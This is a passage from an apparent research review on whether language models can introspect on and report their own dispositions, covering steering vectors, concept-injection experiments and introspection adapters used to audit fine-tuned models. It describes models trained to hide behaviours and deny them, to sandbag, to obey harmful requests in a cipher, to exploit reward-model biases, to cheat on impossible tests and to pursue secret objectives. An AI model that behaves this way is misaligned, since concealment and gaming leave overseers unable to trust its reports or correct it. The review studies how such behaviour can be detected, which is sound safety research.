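Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, come closer to the other two. They studied four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of which they had fine-tuned to take risks. They built steering vectors in nine ways and measured how each one affected the models' behaviour in two games, one with cards and one with balloons, where a player can keep going for more reward at the risk of losing it. They also measured its effect on two questionnaires designed for people, one about personality in general and one about willingness to do risky things. An effect counted only if it was well outside the range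 that random vectors produced. The table shows how many combinations of vector, model and test met this standard:

| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or of a matching personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

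Instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report, but their effect on behaviour relied largely on cues such as choosing larger numbers. When the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, only 32% of that effect remained. They also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report, then reversed the second. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

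The vectors that described a risk-taker changed how the models talked about themselves but not how they played, which counts against the idea that one "risky character" vector normally drives both. The results also count against introspection, since the models' self-reports barely changed when their choices did. Weckauff and colleagues saw a similar separation in their misaligned models, where the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly orthogonal.

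The evidence against introspection is weaker than it looks, though. The vectors built from a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the model played the other game. A model that turns over more cards in one game but is otherwise unchanged would be right to give the same answers as before about investing or dangerous sports. The questionnaires had no questions about the games. A proper test would need to include questions about the behaviour that the vector changed.

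Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could strengthen a link between behaviour and self-description that is weak in ordinary models. That would explain why vectors trained on risky choices changed self-reports so reliably in the earlier experiments. But those experiments also used much more direct questions, different models and different methods of building the vectors.

Even a model that passed the test might not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who point out that every computation in a language model uses its internal states. A model that judges whether a film review is positive reads its own representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody calls this introspection. To show that a model represents its disposition as its own state, they want evidence of a separate monitoring process that researchers could disrupt without disrupting the behaviour. The version of Qwen3 32B that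 chose well but described itself badly shows that a model can have the first ability without the second. It doesn't show that a monitoring process caused the later improvement in self-description, because moving the preferences to earlier layers would be enough to cause it.

Nobody appears to have run the deciding test on a misaligned model, but the tools for it exist. Researchers could take the Qwen model that learned to give risky financial advice and describes itself as misaligned, and calculate the average difference in its activations between harmful and harmless answers to medical questions. Subtracting that difference should make its medical advice safer without new training examples from which it could infer a better character. They would need to confirm that its advice on other subjects was still as harmful, then ask the model how harmful its advice is on each subject. If it reported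 an improvement only in its medical advice, its self-description would be following its behaviour rather than a general persona. If it reported no improvement, the subtraction might have acted on layers that its self-descriptions don't use, so the researchers would have to repeat the test at several depths.

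## What does detecting an injected concept show about self-knowledge?

When a misaligned model describes itself correctly, nobody knows which internal state the description should reflect. Concept injection removes that uncertainty, because researchers put a known state into the model and then ask the model about it. Lindsey introduced the method with Anthropic's Claude models. It has produced some of the most direct evidence that a language model can report something about its own processing, but how that evidence bears on a model's statement "I am misaligned" depends on what the models are detecting.

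### How an injection experiment works

Lindsey first found activations that represent a concept. He gave a model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it began to answer, and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The subtraction cancelled whatever the requests had in common, which left a vector for bread. He made 50 vectors this way from randomly chosen words.

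He then added a vector to the model's activations at one layer while the model processed an unrelated text:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Suppose a layer held only three numbers instead of the thousands that real layers hold. If the request about bread produces (2, 5, 1) and the average word produces (1, 1, 1), the vector is the difference, (1, 4, 0). Injecting it at strength 2 changes activations of (0, 3, 2) to (2, 11, 2).

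The model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model answered. Another Claude model judged the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to notice a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept.

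It matters whether the model reports an injected concept before naming it, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread". A model that had written the word for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong. This happened when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer. The model denied noticing anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself. If the model instead opens with "yes", it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. The vector for bread also has no obvious connection with the word "yes". For this reason Morris and Plunkett, who warned that an intervention can change a report by a route other than introspection, consider detection the existing test that best guards against that problem.

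At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did about as well. The other Claude models did worse, and the more capable of them were not reliably better. The production models made no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply when Lindsey injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. After injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection. Weak injections often went unreported, and with very strong ones the concept took over the answer. For example, a strong "dust" vector made the model claim there was a faint speck of dust.

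Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model also didn't seem to claim detection just to get a chance to talk about the injected concept, because it still detected 18% of injections when the prompt let it discuss any concept after answering "no". But the prompt's explanation helped a great deal. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

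### What happens inside the model

Only Anthropic can examine the inner workings of its Claude models, so other researchers turned to models with public weights. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so any sign of the injection had to come from those results. The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" rather than collecting its answers.

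With a plain explanation of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could use information from its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Documents of about the same length on gardening or the history of introspection in psychology helped much less with this version of the question.

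The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64 layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Testing only a model's written output could therefore miss information the model has already computed. The researchers suggest several reasons for the drop, including training that discourages a model from claiming unusual abilities, but they tested none of them. The helpful prompt didn't work in every model, and in Llama 3.3 70B the same document increased false positives to 97%.

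*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injection to its answer. The paper identifies "gate" features that push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. In earlier layers, just after the point of injection, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features each respond weakly to a disturbance in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Resetting the most important gates to their values without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into normal runs produced false claims of detection up to 25.1% of the time.

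The team then looked for the stage of training at which this ability appears, using Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage. After pretraining, and again after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model claimed to detect thoughts whether or not there was an injection. It first told the two apart after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To check which part of DPO mattered, they started from the supervised version and trained it in several ways:

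| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | +14.4 points |
| Shuffled preference pairs | +0.6 points |
| Reversed preference pairs | −21.8 points |

The subject of the pairs of answers mattered little, since any one domain produced some of the ability and none was essential. The ability depended on the contrast between better and worse answers, but the team can't yet explain why this contrast should teach a model to detect injections.

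Other training appears to suppress this ability. When the team removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. This suggests that Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts as well as to refuse harmful requests.

### Could injection simply make models say "yes"?

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, a question about injected thoughts and a factual question whose answer was "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, an injection shifted both answers towards "yes" by nearly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999. The model's claims to detect a thought were therefore not evidence of introspection.

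Larger models do better on this control, though not perfectly. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, answers to clear factual questions moved by less than 0.2 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. Uncertain answers seem easier to disturb, and a model may well be uncertain about its own thoughts.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, repeats Lindsey's experiment with Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B and adds some strange questions. The models often reported injections in other models too, so the researchers focused on settings where the models reported injections in themselves clearly more often. Even in one of these settings, the injected Qwen model claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump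 was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections at the same layer more often than it did either of these. Suggestibility probably explains some of its "yes" answers, but it can't explain all of them.

Asking where an injection was made avoids the problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The text was the same each time, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Gemma 3 12B was right on 66% of injected trials, Qwen3 4B on 54% and Llama 3.1 8B on 44%, while guessing would be right about 10% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

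Zou and colleagues found small groups of attention heads in the models, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some influenced whether the model reported an injection, and others influenced which position it named. When they combined outputs from two runs with injections at different positions, the model usually named the position carried by the second group, but tended to answer "none" when the first group behaved as though there had been no injection. This is hard to explain as a general push towards one answer.

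The task may still be quite easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of nine sentences had received an injection, using the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. The classifier reached 37.2% even on a network with random weights. A strong injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network uses it. A model can learn to report this trace without broad access to its own computation.

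By the end of pretraining, Olmo's own answers were right 89.6% of the time with the same injection. Macar and colleagues found that detection appears only after DPO, but their task was different. When an injection is certain, the model only has to pick the most disturbed sentence. To answer "yes" or "no" reliably, it also needs a baseline for how much disturbance is normal, which perhaps DPO provides.

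### Does the model know what the injected concept was?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models often detect a disturbance without identifying its content. In their experiments, Qwen reported detecting up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Its mistakes had little to do with the injected concept. When it named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content, a model injected with "trumpets" should sometimes have guessed another instrument.

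The researchers could also change naming much more than detection. In one experiment, they put the concept word in place of "Ok" in the model's earlier reply. This increased correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. These results suggest that models detect something unusual, then say the right word because the vector is still pushing them to talk about that concept.

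Random disturbances can trigger detection too. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) altered activations without injecting a concept, either by adding random noise or by dropout, which switches some activations off at random. They asked the models whether anything had been done to them. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time, but at the highest noise level most did so at least 95.9% of the time. Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 was much less sensitive to random vectors, reporting a strong one in 9 of 100 trials.

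Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. After removing the vector, they asked Qwen 32B to choose the injected concept from a numbered list. They shuffled the list each time so that a tendency to say "love" would not help the model pick the number next to that word. With the best prompt, the model's internal predictions identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89%, but never identified cats or bread. Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (correlation 0.68).

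However, this correlation was not significant in the two larger models they tested, and the prompt that gave the best identification in Qwen 32B left detection at chance. The researchers also accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that the injected concept might persist in the stored results and influence the choice without the model recognising it as an injection. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and identification in Gemma rely on largely separate mechanisms.

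This distinction matters for a model that calls itself misaligned, because reporting that something about it is unusual is different from reporting that it gives harmful advice. With only the kind of anomaly detection Lederman and Mahowald describe, the model would have to guess the rest. Its best guess could be "misaligned", taken from stories about AI systems that go wrong, and in a conversation about AI safety that word might come as readily as "apple".

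### Unusual processing or awareness of one's own state

Singh and colleagues also point out that every injected trial in Lindsey's experiment was unusual, so a model that could detect only unusual processing would do just as well as one that could detect injections. To separate these abilities, they added a "gaslight" condition, which left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with X."

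Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection". But both also often classified the gaslight trials, which manipulated the model through the prompt, as injections. When given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result but also failed to distinguish injection from manipulation through the prompt.

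Singh and colleagues also made the same criticism of a second task in which models predict labels calculated from their own activations. The label described how strongly a model held to a fact it knew, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt said the capital was Rome. Classifiers that saw only the names, before the model had processed them, predicted the label as well as the models did, or better. Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, because the text is the same with and without the injection.

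The gaslight result does not show that the models' reports were baseless. A prompt telling a model that it is obsessed with bread probably puts it in an unusual state. If the model then reports an injected thought, it may be right that its state is unusual but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine self-monitor could represent a state without knowing where it came from. They conclude that evidence for such a monitor is missing, but they don't claim to have shown that models lack one.

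Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the model does more than translate it directly into an answer. Lindsey had already allowed that a model might recognize only that an injected thought was unusual in its context. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that they never claimed to have found the kind of monitoring Singh and colleagues have in mind, and that they don't know whether the hidden signal in Qwen would distinguish an injection from a misleading prompt.

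Much of this dispute is about which abilities count as "introspection". For misaligned models, the amount of information a model's self-report can convey matters more. A general anomaly detector might show a developer that something has changed, but it would react in much the same way to a strange prompt, random noise or a harmful goal.

### From a passing state to a lasting trait

An injected concept is a state that is present in the model's processing when the question is asked. Harmfulness is instead a trait, meaning a tendency, and if Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis is right, a model never computes such a tendency while processing a single text.

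The gap would be narrower if fine-tuning acts like a steering vector that is always on, as some of the small fine-tunes described earlier do. The model would then have something to detect even while reading a question about itself. But a detector of unusual states also needs a normal state for comparison. Lindsey's injections began partway through the prompt, after the model had processed the instructions undisturbed, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' injections ended before the question. A fine-tuned trait is present from the first word to the last, so the model has no undisturbed state to compare it with.

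The model's weights could perhaps supply the comparison. The gates in Gemma formed before any harmful fine-tuning, and a small adapter in another layer might leave them unchanged. A constant vector added by the adapter could then suppress the gates as an injection does, and the model might report that something was wrong with it. Fine-tuning that adjusts every layer is less likely to have this effect, because the later layers can adapt to changes in the earlier ones.

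Macar and colleagues trained a single always-on vector that improved Gemma's detection of new injected concepts by 74.7 points. The model never reported an injected thought when this vector was the only one present. But the training had included examples of the model correctly saying that it detected nothing, so this doesn't show how a model would respond to a constant vector it hadn't been trained to ignore.

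Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also injected emergent misalignment. In one version, they built a vector from the difference in activations between Qwen 32B and a copy that had become misaligned after fine-tuning, and injected it as they had injected "cats" or "bread". In the other, the misaligned copy processed the first exchange and the original model then answered the question. Both versions gave the original model a contrast between normal and misaligned processing that a misaligned model would not have.

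The model showed little sign of detecting the injection. On average, the probability of "yes" to questions about an injection rose by 2.0 points with the vector and 0.8 points with the swapped model. It rose by 16.6 and 11.9 points for debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the researchers don't count the result as detection. The one large exception was a poetically worded prompt that asked whether anything was "echoing" for the model. The probability of "yes" rose by 32.9 points on that prompt and barely changed on the controls, but it was one of many prompts.

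These tests were preliminary, and the researchers didn't verify that their vector captured misalignment instead of some other effect of fine-tuning. They also asked whether a concept had been injected, not whether the model was misaligned. Even if the model had said it was misaligned, the answer would have been hard to interpret, because a malicious vector, like the risk vectors described earlier, could directly change what a model says about itself.

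There is also evidence that models can fail to report a state that affects what they do. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments with a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and was still readable in its activations when it formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error. But no way of asking made it report the state more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Pain is not a harmful disposition, but the result weakens the assumption that a model can report whatever influences its behaviour.

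Studies that steer models towards harmful traits usually don't test whether the models can detect the steering. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports strengthening features for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy in Llama 3.3 70B, then measuring both its self-reports and its behaviour. This can show whether a steered model describes itself differently, but not whether it knows that anything has changed. The paper also warns that how the features are chosen may determine whether steering changes the model's behaviour or only its description of itself.

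A model that can report injected states may still be unable to report states that arise naturally. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, argue that a model should be able to report both natural values and values that researchers have changed, since success with only the changed values would suggest that it is detecting anomalies. When they trained models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron, natural and changed values passed through overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads. A harmful disposition from fine-tuning is closer to a natural value, because nobody inserts it while the model is running.

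Fine-tuning could also make a model more or less willing to report that something is wrong, without giving it better information. Lindsey tested some Claude versions that were trained not to refuse, and several of these often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Gemma was more willing to report a thought after researchers removed its refusal direction. If harmful fine-tuning weakens the same reluctance, a misaligned model might agree more readily to any alarming description of itself. Researchers should therefore also ask such a model about bad traits that it doesn't have.

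A model's explanation of why it is unusual deserves similar caution. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen 32B that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept, when they had actually injected a vector. The model detected this supposed fine-tuning about as well as it detected the injection when they described it correctly. Someone who read only its answers might conclude that it could tell when it had been fine-tuned.

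A direct test could use an adapter small enough to switch on and off while the model is processing a text. Researchers would train the adapter on bad medical advice and check that it makes the model call itself misaligned. They would then switch it on partway through some conversations, leave it on throughout others, and ask the model whether anything had changed and how harmful its advice is. If the model noticed the switch but called itself misaligned only when the adapter was on from the start, detection and self-description would be separate abilities. If it described itself correctly in both cases without noticing the switch, the self-description wouldn't depend on detecting anything unusual and could come from a persona that the adapter adds. An adapter trained on a harmless habit, such as using archaic bird names, would show whether the model was reacting to harm or to any change.

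## Does training a model to report its behaviour give it access to that behaviour?

The misaligned models described so far had no training in describing themselves, and several did so incorrectly. *Introspection Adapters* presents a way to train self-description once and then apply it to models whose behaviour the trainer doesn't know. A model that correctly reports a hidden behaviour after this training may have gained access to its own disposition, or it may have had the information all along and become more willing to share it, as a more candid character would.

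### One reporter for many models

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned 682 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each on examples of a chosen behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, another adds mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling, and others downplay fire risks or always recommend the cheapest home. In some categories, the researchers filtered or rewrote the examples so that they showed the behaviour without naming it.

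They then trained a single LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, to work with all the copies. At each step, they took a few copies, added the shared adapter to each, asked a question such as whether the model had any unusual tendencies, and adjusted the adapter to make the correct description more likely. The weights of copy i during this training are:

weights = W + Δᵢ + A

W is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that taught the copy its behaviour, and A is the shared adapter. Training changes only A. In a second stage, a judge model scored descriptions of held-out copies, and the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

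The base weights W and the adapter A are the same for every copy, so a consistent difference between two copies' answers to the same question must come from their fine-tuning, Δᵢ. If the adapter makes copies it was not trained on describe their own behaviours, their fine-tuned weights must carry information about those behaviours that a single shared adapter can turn into words.

The adapter did this well for new copies of the kinds it had trained on. In Qwen3 models, the share of answers that correctly described the hidden behaviour rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size, so the larger models were no better at describing the behaviour unaided. Training on more categories of behaviour also helped. The 14-billion model correctly described 20.5% of new behaviours with one category in the training set and 64.4%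 with seven.

### Models that the adapter had never seen

A harder test was AuditBench, a set of 56 Llama models trained to have concerning behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of one extra tool and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description of their behaviour.

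Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit biases in a reward model, which grades answers during training. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of these habits with the adapter attached and two without the adapter. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalising, without direct training. But it never stated the goal behind the habits, which was to score well with the reward model.

The team also tested nine models that refuse harmful requests in plain text but obey them in a cipher. The researchers condensed each model's answers into five guesses, and one was right in 57.8% of runs. An outsider who skimmed the training data would not have predicted the behaviour, because much of the data was encrypted. But a determined outsider could have learned the cipher from the first stage of training, which included plain translations. The correct guess, that the model complies with harmful requests,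 was also rather general, and the adapter never mentioned the cipher.

General guesses matter because the adapter often invents behaviours. When the researchers attached it to models without an implanted behaviour, it tended to produce descriptions from its own training set. They also attached it to two models that another team had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. These models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. But they typically claimed to need a password before answering correctly, which is how the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set behaved. The researchers had no harmless Llama models as a control.

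The mix of training behaviours also affects the confessions. Adding 100 harmless characters, such as a safety-focused medical expert, cut the rate of correct descriptions for one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that the adapter had learned to expect fewer harmful behaviours. The adapter's expectation about what models usually confess to can therefore add to or subtract from whatever the weights reveal.

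### Reporting the behaviour or reporting the training

The correct answers in the adapter's training described the behaviour each copy's examples were meant to teach. Some copies never showed that behaviour in the researchers' tests, particularly where it appeared in only a small share of the examples. The researchers kept these copies in the training set, and leaving them out made no clear difference. The adapter therefore learned to report the change fine-tuning had made to a model, whether or not the model acted on it, so a model could describe a disposition it doesn't have and still score as correct.

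Researchers could easily test this because the copies already exist. They could hold out the copies that were trained on a behaviour but never show it, then check whether the adapter still makes them claim it. If it does, a correct report is evidence about the training data but only weak evidence of what the model will do.

The same problem would arise with emergent misalignment, which none of the four test groups was designed to show. An adapter might well make a model trained on bad medical advice admit to giving it, but that would only describe the training examples. To describe the emergent disposition, the model would also have to report the stereotypes or villainous ambitions that did not appear in those examples.

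A second difficulty is that a model can reveal a habit by performing it. A model that mentions tidal pools on every subject will also mention them when asked about itself, and a judge may accept that as a description of the habit. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reports the same confusion with a different method, in which pushing a model's activations towards a learned behaviour could make it answer in French instead of saying in English that it answers in French.

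Conditional behaviours are better evidence, because asking a model about itself doesn't trigger them. One AuditBench model praises work only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic, and another writes code that cheats on impossible tests. Neither reported this when asked directly. With adapters trained on other behaviours, they described their own behaviour correctly in 22% and 26% of answers.

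The researchers then trained new adapters on copies of these two models, so every copy had the hidden behaviour and no training answer mentioned it. The original models still described it in 8% and 10% of answers. A reporter that could only detect changes made by fine-tuning would have missed the behaviour, because there was no change to detect. The concept injection experiments raised the worry that a model needs an undisturbed state for comparison. This result weakens that worry, although the rates are low.

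### Better access or a more candid character

A very small adapter produces much of the effect. In Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 68.9% of the success rate of a full adapter covering every layer. Adding one fixed vector at layer 20 raised the success rate to 2.38 times the model's unaided rate. A fixed vector can't contain hundreds of different behaviours, so the descriptions must draw on information already in each copy of the model. *Introspection Adapters* concludes that the method brings out a latent ability rather than teaching a new one.

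The team also translated one model's activations into words, layer by layer. This model had learned to attach a warning label to every sentence. While it answered a question about itself, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in its middle layers. They faded before the last layers unless the adapter was applied, in which case they persisted into the answer. The team takes this as a sign that the adapter switches on an "introspection mode". However, a model that labels every sentence would probably have such words in its activations whatever it was discussing, so they may reflect the habit itself rather than introspection.

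An introspection mode could simply be a persona. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, the usual Assistant describes itself as an ordinary assistant, and an adapter might replace it with a character who admits to odd behaviour. Informal experiments from August 2026 looked for such a character using the released Llama adapters and copies. The experimenters steered the copies with ready-made role vectors instead of the adapter. The "spy" and "comedian" vectors matched and sometimes beat the adapter's detection rate, although the experimenters had expected the spy to conceal things. Those vectors came from prompts unrelated to self-description.

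This favours the idea that the adapter works partly by changing the model's character. It doesn't suggest that the content of the model's answers comes from a stereotype. One copy had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey, which no stock spy does. When steered to act as a spy, that copy described its conversations as journeys that circle back to the start. But the answer also reads like an example of the habit, and a vector that makes a model talkative could reveal habits without making the model more aware of them.

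The results are very preliminary. The experimenters tried several roles on a limited pool of copies, so some vectors could have done well by luck. They didn't test AuditBench, where the models resist questioning, and they acknowledge that the adapter may be more precise, meaning fewer of its claims are false. Steering towards or away from the usual Assistant didn't improve self-reports, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the persona explanation.

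The researchers also wrote the openings of the models' answers. Correct confessions fell sharply after a misleading opening, and even a neutral one led the original Llama to claim a behaviour it didn't have. The fall suggests that the reports depend heavily on what the answer has already said, which fits a persona better than a reading of a stable disposition. But the original model also made false claims after a neutral opening without the adapter, so this weakness is common to language models in general. A person who introspects well can also be talked into a false confession.

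### Training a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) give the clearest case of training that makes a model more candid without giving it new access to its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective they told it to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more.

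When questioned afterwards, the trained model admitted to having a secret objective almost every time it had one, and almost never when it didn't. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of accuracy, was 0.98 out of 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a secret objective. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

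The model didn't need to introspect on its weights in this experiment, because the secret objective was written in the prompt and the original model could already read it well enough to carry it out. Training changed whether the model told the truth about the objective, which it still pursued as successfully as before. The trained model was only slightly worse at detecting secret objectives when the researchers gave it records of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out and questioned it as though it had done them. In those cases it was reporting another model's behaviour from the record.

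The researchers also added instructions during the fine-tuning. One described an assistant with "uncompromising honesty" and increased the details revealed in two of the four tasks. Another told the model to admit only factual errors and reduced the details to zero in two tasks. This contrast resembles inoculation prompting. A third instruction told the model to be dishonest. By the same logic, this should have made the honest answers especially strong evidence of an honest character, but it increased the details revealed in only one task. Character therefore explains only some of the results.

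Training a misaligned model to report its behaviour would help only if the model already had the information. The team expects that models could learn an objective from examples without being able to describe it. If candour training made the Qwen models that call themselves aligned admit to being harmful, concealment would explain their earlier answers better than ignorance would. But the models might only have learned that admitting fault is the expected reply, so the team would need to ask harmless models the same questions.

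### The missing outside reader

None of these results settles whether a model with an adapter has privileged access. *Introspection Adapters* says that further tests are needed to establish whether the method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, though the abstract of its conference version uses the phrase "faithful introspection". The missing control is a different model that is given the same training, studies the same fine-tuned weights or activations, and tries to describe the behaviour.

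It is surprisingly hard to say who is reading whom. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025), which introduced the method that introspection adapters extend, points out that the order of the additions makes no difference:

(W + Δᵢ) + A = (W + A) + Δᵢ

A fine-tuned model with an added adapter that lets it describe itself can also be seen as a trained reader with another model's changes loaded into it. Both descriptions fit the same network giving the same answers, so the accuracy of those answers can't show which description is right.

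In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) adopt the second description. They load frozen weight changes onto a reader and ask it what the changes contain. They also train it on cases with no change and with random changes, to discourage it from inventing behaviours. A judge accepted at least one of the reader's 100 attempts per change for 16% of new changes that taught a behaviour and 2% of those that taught knowledge. These figures suggest that a general reader may need many tries, but they aren't comparable with those for introspection adapters, which were tested differently and on different behaviours.

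A reader that shares no weights with the model would be a cleaner control. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) classified what LoRA adapters do from the weights alone, so some of the information is available to such a reader, at least when the task is to choose a category. Writing a description is harder. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to simulate a tiny network from its weights. The model couldn't chain the calculations in a single pass, and needed five passes with ordinary code doing some of the arithmetic in between. If such a reader failed to describe a fine-tuned Llama, the most likely reason would be that the calculations were too hard for it.

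*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the missing control. The researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had made for their own purposes. They used 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to measure whether each version had become safer or riskier than the original, then trained adapters to make the models report these changes. The correct answers came from measured behaviour, which avoids rewarding a model for describing its training.

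For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers on the activations that the fine-tuned models produced while reading the same questions. The table shows average scores out of 100, which combine accuracy with a measure that gives rare answers equal weight:

| Source of the answer | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models and categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, asked directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
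| Random guessing | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Always the commonest answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Adapter that handles the fine-tuning change separately | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |
| Classifier on the same activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |

Without training, the models were worse than random guessing at saying how their safety had changed. The adapters did much better, but so did the classifiers, which beat both adapters on familiar models with new categories. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores don't establish a clear advantage for training a model to introspect. The classifiers are small programs with no self to describe, yet they could extract the information from the activations. Unlike the classifiers, the adapters could also write detailed reports, but nobody tested whether an outside language model could do so from the same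 activations.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes copies of a model that are trained to answer questions about the original model's activations. Without more training, they can also answer questions about activations from fine-tuned versions. The AuditBench investigator succeeded 44% of the time with an oracle, against 59% with the introspection adapter. That gap isn't evidence of privileged access, because the adapter had trained on hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviours and the oracle had trained on none. More training can also make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on models with a secret word can start to miss particular concepts.

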